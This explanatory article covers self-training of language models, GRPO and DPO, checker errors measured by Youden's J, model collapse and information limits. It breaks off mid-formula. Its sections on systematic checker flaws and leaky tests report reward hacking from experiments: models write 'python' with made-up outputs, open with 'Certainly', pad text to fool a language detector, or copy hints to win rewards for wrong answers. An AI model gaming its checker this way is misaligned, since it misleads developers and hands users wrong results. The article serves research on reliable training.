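# Filtered samples, AI judges and majority votes as training signals: how much each says about correctness

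## How a model is trained on its own outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a maths problem, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until it has produced a full solution. Two runs on the same problem usually give different solutions, and often one is right and the other wrong. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, in a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it in post-training. People once wrote nearly all the text for both stages, but models now generate a good part of it, and in post-training that text often comes from the model being trained.

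Methods that train a model on its own outputs share one loop. The model generates several samples for each problem in a set. A sample, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete output, including the reasoning and the final answer. A checker then accepts or rejects each sample, or gives it a score. The checker may be a comparison with an answer key, a run of a program, another language model acting as judge, or a vote among the samples. A training step then changes the model's parameters to make the accepted samples more probable, and the loop starts again. Nobody has to write worked solutions, because the model generates all the reasoning and the checker provides a verdict, often just yes or no.

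Two measures of progress are pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves a problem one time in four has a pass@1 of 25% on it and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The loop relies on the gap between the two. When the checker picks out a correct solution that the model finds only occasionally, training on it can make the model produce that solution nearly every time.

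The best-known example, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which started from a pretrained model and gave it no human solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model drew 16 samples for each of 32 questions. A sample earned a reward if its final answer matched the key or its program passed the tests, and an equally weighted reward for keeping to the required format. After 10,400 steps, or about five million samples, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later models have scored much higher. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, reports that most open reasoning models are now based on this recipe.

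### Three ways to train on the verdicts

The simplest method is to discard the rejected samples and fine-tune the model on the rest as if a person had written them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, describes this and competing methods in a single framework, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each sample's probability. For this method, the coefficient is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong samples have no effect on training. The timing of sampling also matters. In DeepSeek's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, drawing fresh samples from the current model worked about as well at first as drawing them all beforehand, and clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

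Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the rejected samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences: the model writes two answers to a prompt, a person marks the better one, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

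Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. For maths problems, a correct and an incorrect sample make a pair, so no person needs to mark them.

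Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1, is a form of reinforcement learning, that is, learning from rewards on the model's own attempts. It compares every sample with the others for the same problem. If the group has G samples with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then sample i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Training raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers that of samples with a negative one, in proportion. Two brakes keep the model from lurching: a clipping rule limits what any one update can gain by changing a sample's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

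Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the model's four samples end in 408, 398, 418 and 398. Graded against the answer key, they get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the correct sample and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Now suppose the key is misprinted and lists the answer as 398.

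| Final answer | Reward, correct key | Advantage | Reward, misprinted key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |

The formula has no term for correctness, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, as Gupta and Joshi put it. Rare successes also get more weight. A single accepted sample in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, more than twice the advantage when one in four is accepted. When all samples in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common, since a model that solves a problem one time in sixteen will fail on all 16 samples in about 36% of groups.

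In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, GRPO beat fine-tuning on freshly drawn accepted samples. But that comparison changed two things at once. GRPO penalized wrong samples, and it used graded scores from a trained reward model, while the fine-tuning used a right-or-wrong rule. In practice, developers combine the methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that after a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, a mixture of accepted reasoning samples and other material, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

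A model's pass@1 can rise without the model becoming able to solve new problems. DeepSeek compared its 7-billion-parameter maths model before and after GRPO and found that the majority answer among its samples was correct more often, but pass@k had not improved. DeepSeek interpreted this as a sign that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Researchers call such a shift in probability towards outputs a model already favours "sharpening".

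### External checks and generator echo

What a model can learn from its own outputs depends on how they are judged. The range of methods starts with external checks, which test correctness independently of the model being trained. Some compare the model's answer with an answer key. Unit tests run the model's program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. DeepSeek relied on checks of this kind for R1's reasoning and kept learned reward models out of that stage because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

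External checkers can also be wrong. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and found that four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Unit tests can let a faulty program through. Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem. Youden's J, a standard measure of how closely a checker's verdicts follow correctness, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for an uninformative one and negative for a misleading one.

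The other end is generator echo, meaning training data or rewards that depend only on the model's own output distribution and on chance. The pure case is retraining on unfiltered samples. Fine-tuning on a sample raises its probability and lowers the total probability of the other outputs, since probabilities must add up to one. Because the model draws each output in proportion to its probability, these changes cancel on average, and any net change comes from chance in which outputs were drawn. In symbols, the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the model's own samples is $\sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$.

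Over many rounds that luck adds up and causes model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs pollute the next generation's training data. Rare outputs disappear first, and later the model settles into a narrow distribution that barely resembles the original. The simplest case is a model with a fixed list of possible outputs, where each generation copies the frequencies in the last one's samples. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and once it is missing, it cannot return in later generations. Eventually only one output survives, and each output's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. A model that starts out answering a question correctly 60% of the time therefore has a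 60% chance of ending up always right and a 40% chance of ending up always wrong. Its expected accuracy is unchanged, but its answers no longer vary. Real language models need not go that far in a few rounds. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessors' text, its performance declined, but it kept some of what it had learned. Mixing in 10% of the original data each round left only minor damage.

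A model retrained on its own outputs can improve if a verifier filters out the bad ones. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The images degenerated without a filter, but when an outside verifier discarded the bad ones, they grew sharper until they looked comparable to those of a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 digits.

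### How much of the data is new

It now matters in practice which end a method is nearer to, because models write so much of the text that other models learn from. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) reports that about 40% of the training text of Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic, as were 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection. Developers use synthetic text because the supply of good human text no longer keeps pace with the computing power available to train on it, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) were pretrained entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

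Researchers disagree about how much model-generated text contains information its generator did not already have. The pessimistic view rests on model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data. Others think the experiments behind that view are a poor guide to practice. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, and objected that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after every round, which developers do not do. When Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original text and added synthetic text each round, the test error of their small language models stayed level or fell. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues still take the loss of rare material seriously.

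The effect of training on generated text depends largely on what the generator was given to work from. Most synthetic pretraining text is rephrased: a model turns a web page into, say, a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the text doesn't just repeat what the model already knew, even if nobody checks it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found evidence that the generator's own knowledge matters little in rephrasing. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on rephrased text mixed with ordinary web text, and its average benchmark score was 15.31 with a generator of one billion parameters and 14.76 with one of 27 billion. If the generator's knowledge were the source of the benefit, the larger generator should have led to the higher score. Textbook-style text, which a model writes largely from what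 it has already learned, gives worse results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that training on mixtures containing it shows patterns that collapse theory predicts, whereas rephrased text does no visible harm.

Synthetic data can also be useful without adding new information. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a generator trained on the same collection of text as the model it serves, with no stronger teacher, and credits the improvement to better use of that collection. Collapse is inevitable in a closed loop, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that in a network of models learning from one another, even a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid it, provided its sources are themselves stable.

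A model's own solutions to maths problems come close to that closed loop. There is no web page behind them, and beyond the problem itself the only thing that can enter from outside is the checker's verdict. Four families of methods get that verdict from something weaker than a full external check, or from the model itself:

- The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from 2022, fine-tunes a model on those of its samples that reach a known answer, whatever the reasoning that led there.
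- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes its preferences from a language model that judges outputs by a rubric written by people.
- Self-rewarding models act as their own judges and train on the scores they give.
- Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), one of the methods that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse, treats the most common final answer among a model's samples as correct and rewards every sample that agrees with it.

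## Measuring how much a reward says about correctness

### Three meanings of "correct"

A reward can carry information about correctness only once someone has defined "correct". For a solution to a maths problem, it could mean that the final answer is right, that the reasoning is sound, or that people prefer the solution to others. These often coincide, but not always. In the earlier example, 17 × 24 = 408, a sample that computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them has a right answer and sound reasoning. A sample that gets 350 and 58 for those products also reaches 408, but only because its mistakes cancel out, so its reasoning is unsound. Readers may prefer a sample that ends in 398 to both of these if it is neatly laid out and they don't check the arithmetic.

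A checker can be perfect by one of these standards and flawed by another. Suppose 20% of a model's samples reach the right answer, and a quarter of those get there by faulty reasoning. Then 15 samples in 100 reach the right answer by sound reasoning. An exact answer key makes no errors about final answers, but it also accepts five of the other 85 samples. Gupta and Joshi make the same point: if developers want valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Preference is a different kind of target because it depends on whose preferences count, and two people can disagree without either being mistaken.

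In most experiments on maths and code, researchers judge correctness by the final answer, or by whether a program passes a thorough set of tests, because these are easy to check. The standard they treat as the truth is usually another checker that they trust more than the reward they are measuring.

### Scoring a checker

Two numbers describe a checker that only accepts or rejects. The true-positive rate T is the share of correct samples it accepts, and the false-positive rate F is the share of wrong samples it accepts. Youden's J is the difference, T − F. A checker that accepts everything, nothing or a random half therefore has a J of 0.

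Methods that fine-tune on accepted samples also depend on the share of those samples that are correct. Filtering multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by T/F. Suppose a model is right on 20% of its samples, so the odds are 1 to 4. A strict checker that accepts 90% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 9, which makes 69% of the accepted samples correct. A lenient checker that accepts 95% of correct samples and 65% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by only 1.46, which makes 27% correct. Any checker with a positive J raises the share of correct samples. If the model reproduced the accepted mixture exactly after each round, and the checker's errors stayed random, six rounds of filtering with the lenient checker would raise the odds slightly more than one round with the strict one.

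Mutual information measures how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about whether a sample is correct. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

where $x$ is the probability of "yes". It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. For a sample that has a 20% chance of being correct, it is 0.72 bits, and a perfect checker removes all of it. The strict checker removes half. It accepts 26% of the samples, and since 69% of these are correct, 0.89 bits of uncertainty remain about each. It rejects the other 74%, of which fewer than 3% are correct, leaving 0.18 bits. The average left over is 0.36 bits, so the verdict supplied 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36.

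| Checker | T | F | J | Correct among accepted | Bits per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 0.72 |
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 69% | 0.36 |
| Lenient | 95% | 65% | 0.3 | 27% | 0.06 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Inverted | 10% | 90% | −0.8 | 3% | 0.36 |

The inverted checker supplies as many bits as the strict one. Anyone who knew it was inverted could flip its verdicts, but a training algorithm uses the rewards as given. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) rewards unit tests for the mutual information between their results and the correctness of programs, and must therefore set the reward to zero when the covariance between the two is negative. This is equivalent to checking the sign of $J$, because the covariance is $w(1-w)J$ for a model that is wrong with probability $w$.

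The number of bits in a reward is also a poor guide to how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers a developer who trains several models and picks one by its test score. Choosing among eight models conveys at most three bits about correctness, but a single bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one.

J also has the advantage of not depending on how good the model is. If the model were right on only 2% of samples, the strict checker's J would still be 0.8, but only 16% of the accepted samples would be correct and each verdict would give 0.05 bits. For this reason, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, warn against using the share of accepted samples that are correct to compare checkers that graded different models.

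### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with an imperfect checker, and J turned out to be the number that decides the direction of training. The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the model's samples for a problem are wrong with probability $w$. Suppose also that the checker's errors are random, so every correct sample has the same chance T of earning a reward of 1, and every wrong sample has the same chance F. In a large group of samples, the average reward is then

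$$\bar{r} = T(1-w) + Fw = T - Jw$$

Because each reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})}$. Putting these into GRPO's formula gives the average advantages:

$$\text{correct samples: } \frac{T-\bar{r}}{s} = \frac{Jw}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong samples: } \frac{F-\bar{r}}{s} = -\frac{J(1-w)}{s}$$

The difference between the two is $J/s$. Since $s$ is positive, the sign of $J$ determines whether correct or wrong samples score higher. For the model that is right 20% of the time, the difference is 2.5 with a perfect checker, 1.82 with the strict one, 0.66 with the lenient one and −1.82 with the inverted one.

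A little more algebra turns the gap into a speed. Let a single number $z$ stand for the model's tendency to be wrong, with $w = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Making a wrong sample more probable pushes $z$ up in proportion to $1-w$, and making a correct one more probable pushes it down in proportion to $w$. Averaged over the model's samples, the push is $-w(1-w)J/s$. A small change in $z$ then changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much, which gives

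$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong samples shrinks towards zero. If J is negative, it grows until the model is always wrong. At exactly zero, nothing but chance moves it. The equation also implies that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because the right-hand side is zero when $w = 1$.

The paper's title refers to what happens while J is positive. A noisier checker slows learning (Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps), but training reaches the same end point. This assumes that GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy is switched off. With the penalty on, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so a noisy checker leaves the model permanently worse off.

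Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems, graded its programs with unit tests, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of eight samples, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

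| J | T | F | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly steep for a checker so close to neutral. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a deteriorating model writes longer programs. The training software gave zero reward to any sample over the length limit, which would have pushed the real J further down. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy checkers would eventually have led to the same accuracy as the clean one.

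The two checkers with a J of 0.3 performed differently, which follows from the formula. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap $J/s$ is 1.56 for the checker that wrongly rejects and 0.68 for the one that wrongly accepts, because the first gives rewards rarely and rare rewards have a smaller standard deviation. The difference is smaller with groups of only eight, since most groups then contain no sample that the first checker accepts. The order should reverse late in training, a stage these runs did not reach, because in theory the share of wrong samples falls as $1/t^2$ if the checker accepts every correct sample and as $1/t$ if it rejects some.

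In most other experiments with random errors, models also tolerated a lot of them. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. Inverting 20% of groups lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, and inverting 30% lowered them by about two, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was 0.4 in that run and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

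How random errors are distributed also matters. Flipping 10% of verdicts gives a J of 0.8 whether the flips hit whole groups or scattered samples. When Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, the best validation score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 of clean training. When they inverted the results of individual samples at the same rate, it was 0.864. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, but this happens to only one group in ten, so the other nine outweigh it. Scattered flips instead change how samples rank against each other within a group. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

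### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that all wrong samples are equally likely to pass the checker. Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability, among correct samples or among wrong ones, doesn't depend on the problem or the output, and systematic if it does. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

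Their experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They took an exact checker, added one flaw at a time and trained two models against each version for 500 steps, with four samples per problem. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
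| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

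Random errors delayed learning and somewhat reduced final performance, especially for OLMo. Systematic rejections of correct answers did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them, and both then learned arithmetic.

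The sign rule failed when the checker with the "python" flaw wrongly accepted answers. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so its T was always 100% and its J could not fall below zero. Under the rule, the model should at worst have stopped improving, but it ended up far below where it had started. The rule assumes that all wrong samples have an equal chance of being accepted, whereas here a wrong answer containing "python" always earned the same full reward as a correct one. The model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, rather than adding the word to a good solution. It had no way of running the code, and the made-up numbers were wrong.

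In the "Certainly" case, the model learned to open with that word and then solve the sum more or less properly. Soon nearly every sample earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy plateaued.

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues computed what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They graded the untrained model's samples with the exact checker, calculated each sample's advantage, and averaged it over the samples that contained the trigger. A negative value means that samples with the trigger are usually worse than the rest. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

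| Trigger phrase | Share of samples containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that goes with bad answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over. If the phrase is rare, training on the correct answers eliminates it before it becomes common. Phrases that go with good answers lead to a plateau whether they are common or rare.

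J at the start of training would not have distinguished these cases. Since "reason step by" appeared in about one sample in eight, the checker's initial J was about 0.85, higher than that of the strict checker above, but the run still collapsed. The run with "to the result" had about the same initial J and ended at 68%. Egashira and colleagues also changed the checker that accepted answers close to the true value so that it accepted only those that erred on one side. This removed half of the wrongful acceptances without adding any, so the initial J rose, but the results got worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

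Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain length range, the models struggled to hit that range, and in most settings training was only slower. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, Qwen and OLMo did not learn to exploit it. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it. The damage therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. All of these flaws were deliberately added to a simple task, but the main results held across three random seeds and for a model with 32 billion parameters.

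*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the same process in more general terms. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for the kind of training that produced R1. The paper considers a checker that accepts every correct sample and also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of samples it accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted samples that are wrong, then the share of all samples that are correct is $p(1-q)$. In this idealized model, training never lowers $p$, but $q$ can rise too, and if it rises fast enough, correctness falls even as the reward rises.

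Two effects change $q$. First, each update reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they are. Second, correct samples and accepted errors share features, so making correct samples more probable than rejected ones may also make accepted errors even more probable, or it may hold them back.

Moya and colleagues also produced a collapse in their own experiment, in which a model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits of the result, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They first fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. If the model had reproduced this mixture exactly, the checker's J would have been 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's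 answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so J was less than 0.01. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the model still improved when random errors reduced J to only 0.3.

### Leaky unit tests

Accidental flaws can be less harmful than planted ones. The unit tests that come with programming datasets accept many wrong programs, and their errors are systematic because they accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per problem, while the other required them to pass a newer set of about 105 per problem. The runs were otherwise the same, and Zhang had fixed the main analysis in advance.

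After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, and the extra reward had done almost no harm. The two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points (upper confidence limit 0.75) on held-out problems graded with the newer tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

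The model had an opportunity to exploit the tests. In about one in eight of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. But the model already wrote these kinds of wrong programs before training, and it showed no sign of settling on a trick. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model was already making, and that the model did not learn new ones from them.

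A likely reason is that each weak set of tests accepts different wrong programs. Writing "python" earns a reward on every sum, but a program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise does not help on the next, so the model has no general habit to learn. Stronger models or longer training might change this. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and extended it to 800 steps, the share of false positives still did not grow, although for one of the two models a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected.

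The study also shows that a better checker can still be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the newer tests had defects or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow for.

### Measuring J while the model changes

A training method therefore needs J measured at least twice, once at the start and again on the model's own outputs as training goes on. The first measurement shows, before any training, whether the reward favours correct answers over wrong ones. If J is zero or negative, more training will not help. The later measurements show whether the model has found a way to earn rewards for wrong answers. In the runs with the "python" and "Certainly" flaws, the false-positive rate climbed towards 100% and J fell towards zero, which an audit of a few hundred fresh samples would have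 caught. The samples have to be fresh because outputs collected before training won't contain tricks the model learned later. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end.

The training log cannot replace these audits. Moya and colleagues proved that if the checker's verdicts are the only feedback, the complete record of training looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. A rise in acceptance from 40% to 99% could mean that the model has mastered the task or that it has learned to get wrong answers accepted. Telling which has happened requires a source of truth outside the checker, even if the method is appealing because it trains without one.

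That source can be easy to obtain. For his leaky tests, Zhang drew 16 samples per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. The counts predicted well which problems would later produce undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find a checker's errors without human judgement, by rewriting correct answers. If the checker rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning, that is a certain false negative, and if it accepts one that changes the meaning, that is a certain false positive. Tests like this also show which kinds of output the checker gets wrong, which J does not show because it is a single average.

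In one run, Plesner and colleagues rewarded a model using a 4-billion-parameter language model's predictions of whether programs would pass their tests. They could see this checker fail because they also ran the actual tests on validation problems. The reward kept rising, but the trained model's score on those tests peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652.

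## Whether a model can improve without outside information

Suppose a model is trained without an answer key, tests, people, another model or anything else from outside. It writes the samples and also supplies the signal that accepts or rejects them. In some experiments, models trained this way have become more accurate, even though a short, valid argument shows that they can gain no new information about maths. Both can be true because accuracy can rise without new information.

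### The data-processing argument

In each round of a closed loop, the training data depend only on the current model and on chance. Processing data cannot add information about anything outside them. The next model therefore cannot contain more information about the correct answers than the current one does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put this formally. Let $X$ stand for whatever makes answers correct, $Z_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds, and $D_t$ for the data it generates. They form a chain in which each link depends only on the one before it and on chance:

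$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$$

For any such chain, a theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the same measure that gave the bits per verdict above. Random sampling offers no way round this, because chance is unrelated to $X$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, make the same argument under the explicit assumption that no outside signal enters.

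In a simple example of the inequality, two countries signed a treaty in either May or June, with equal odds, and the model's memory of such dates is right 90% of the time. The model then has 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits of information about the month. A successor that copies the model's belief with 90% reliability is right when both steps succeed or both fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so it has only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, the most any copy could have.

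Retraining a model on its own unfiltered samples does not change it on average, and more samples would not help. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that even with unlimited samples, the best possible imitator of a model is an exact copy of it.

### What counts as outside information

Most loops that work well break the assumption about where the data come from. If an outside signal $S$, such as a test result, also influences training, Li and colleagues' bound becomes

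$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information about correctness that the signal adds to what the model already contains. STaR has such a signal because its filter compares answers with a key. A chess program that trains only on games against itself has one too because, as Zenil and colleagues note, the program produces all the games but the rules determine who won. A loop can therefore receive outside information even if no person wrote any of its training text. The extra term raises the ceiling but doesn't guarantee any improvement. The checker that accepted anything containing "python" also supplied an outside signal, yet the models trained on it got worse.

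It is harder to say whether an AI judge counts as outside information. Li and colleagues treat a judge as an outside signal if it stays fixed while the model changes. That makes sense if the judge has knowledge the original model lacks, but a frozen copy of the original model has none. With that copy as the judge, everything in the loop derives from the original model and chance, so no later version can contain more information about $X$ than the original did. The frozen copy can at most restore information that later versions have lost.

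Keeping the judge fixed can still prevent a lot of damage. Li and colleagues used a judge that inferred from a conversation what the user wanted and assessed whether replies complied. They trained each version on the previous version's verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's critiques looked plausible, so the decline was hard to notice from within the training loop.

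### Having an answer without reliably giving it

The inequality limits information, but a model can become more accurate without gaining information. Suppose a problem has 15 possible answers, all equally likely in advance, and a model gives the right one in 30% of samples and each of the 14 others in 5%. A single sample reduces the uncertainty about which answer is right from log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits to 3.55, so it conveys only 0.36 bits. The model as a whole conveys all 3.91 bits, because anyone who draws enough samples will see which answer is most common. In 100 samples, the right answer appears about 30 times and each wrong one about five times. Training the model to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy from 30% to 100%, while the information in the model stays at 3.91 bits.

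The same training can also do harm. If the model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training it to always give its most common answer lowers its accuracy on that question to zero. The data-processing argument applies equally to both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether training will help or harm. That depends on whether the model's most common answers tend to be right, which only experiments can settle.

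Maths raises a further problem for the argument. The question "17 × 24" already determines its answer, so for a reasoner with unlimited time the answer contains no new information at all. Mutual information ignores the work of extracting something from data. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of $n$ numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 at an unknown position. The list contains $\log_2 n$ bits about that position, but a learner who has looked at only $b$ entries has on average

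$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

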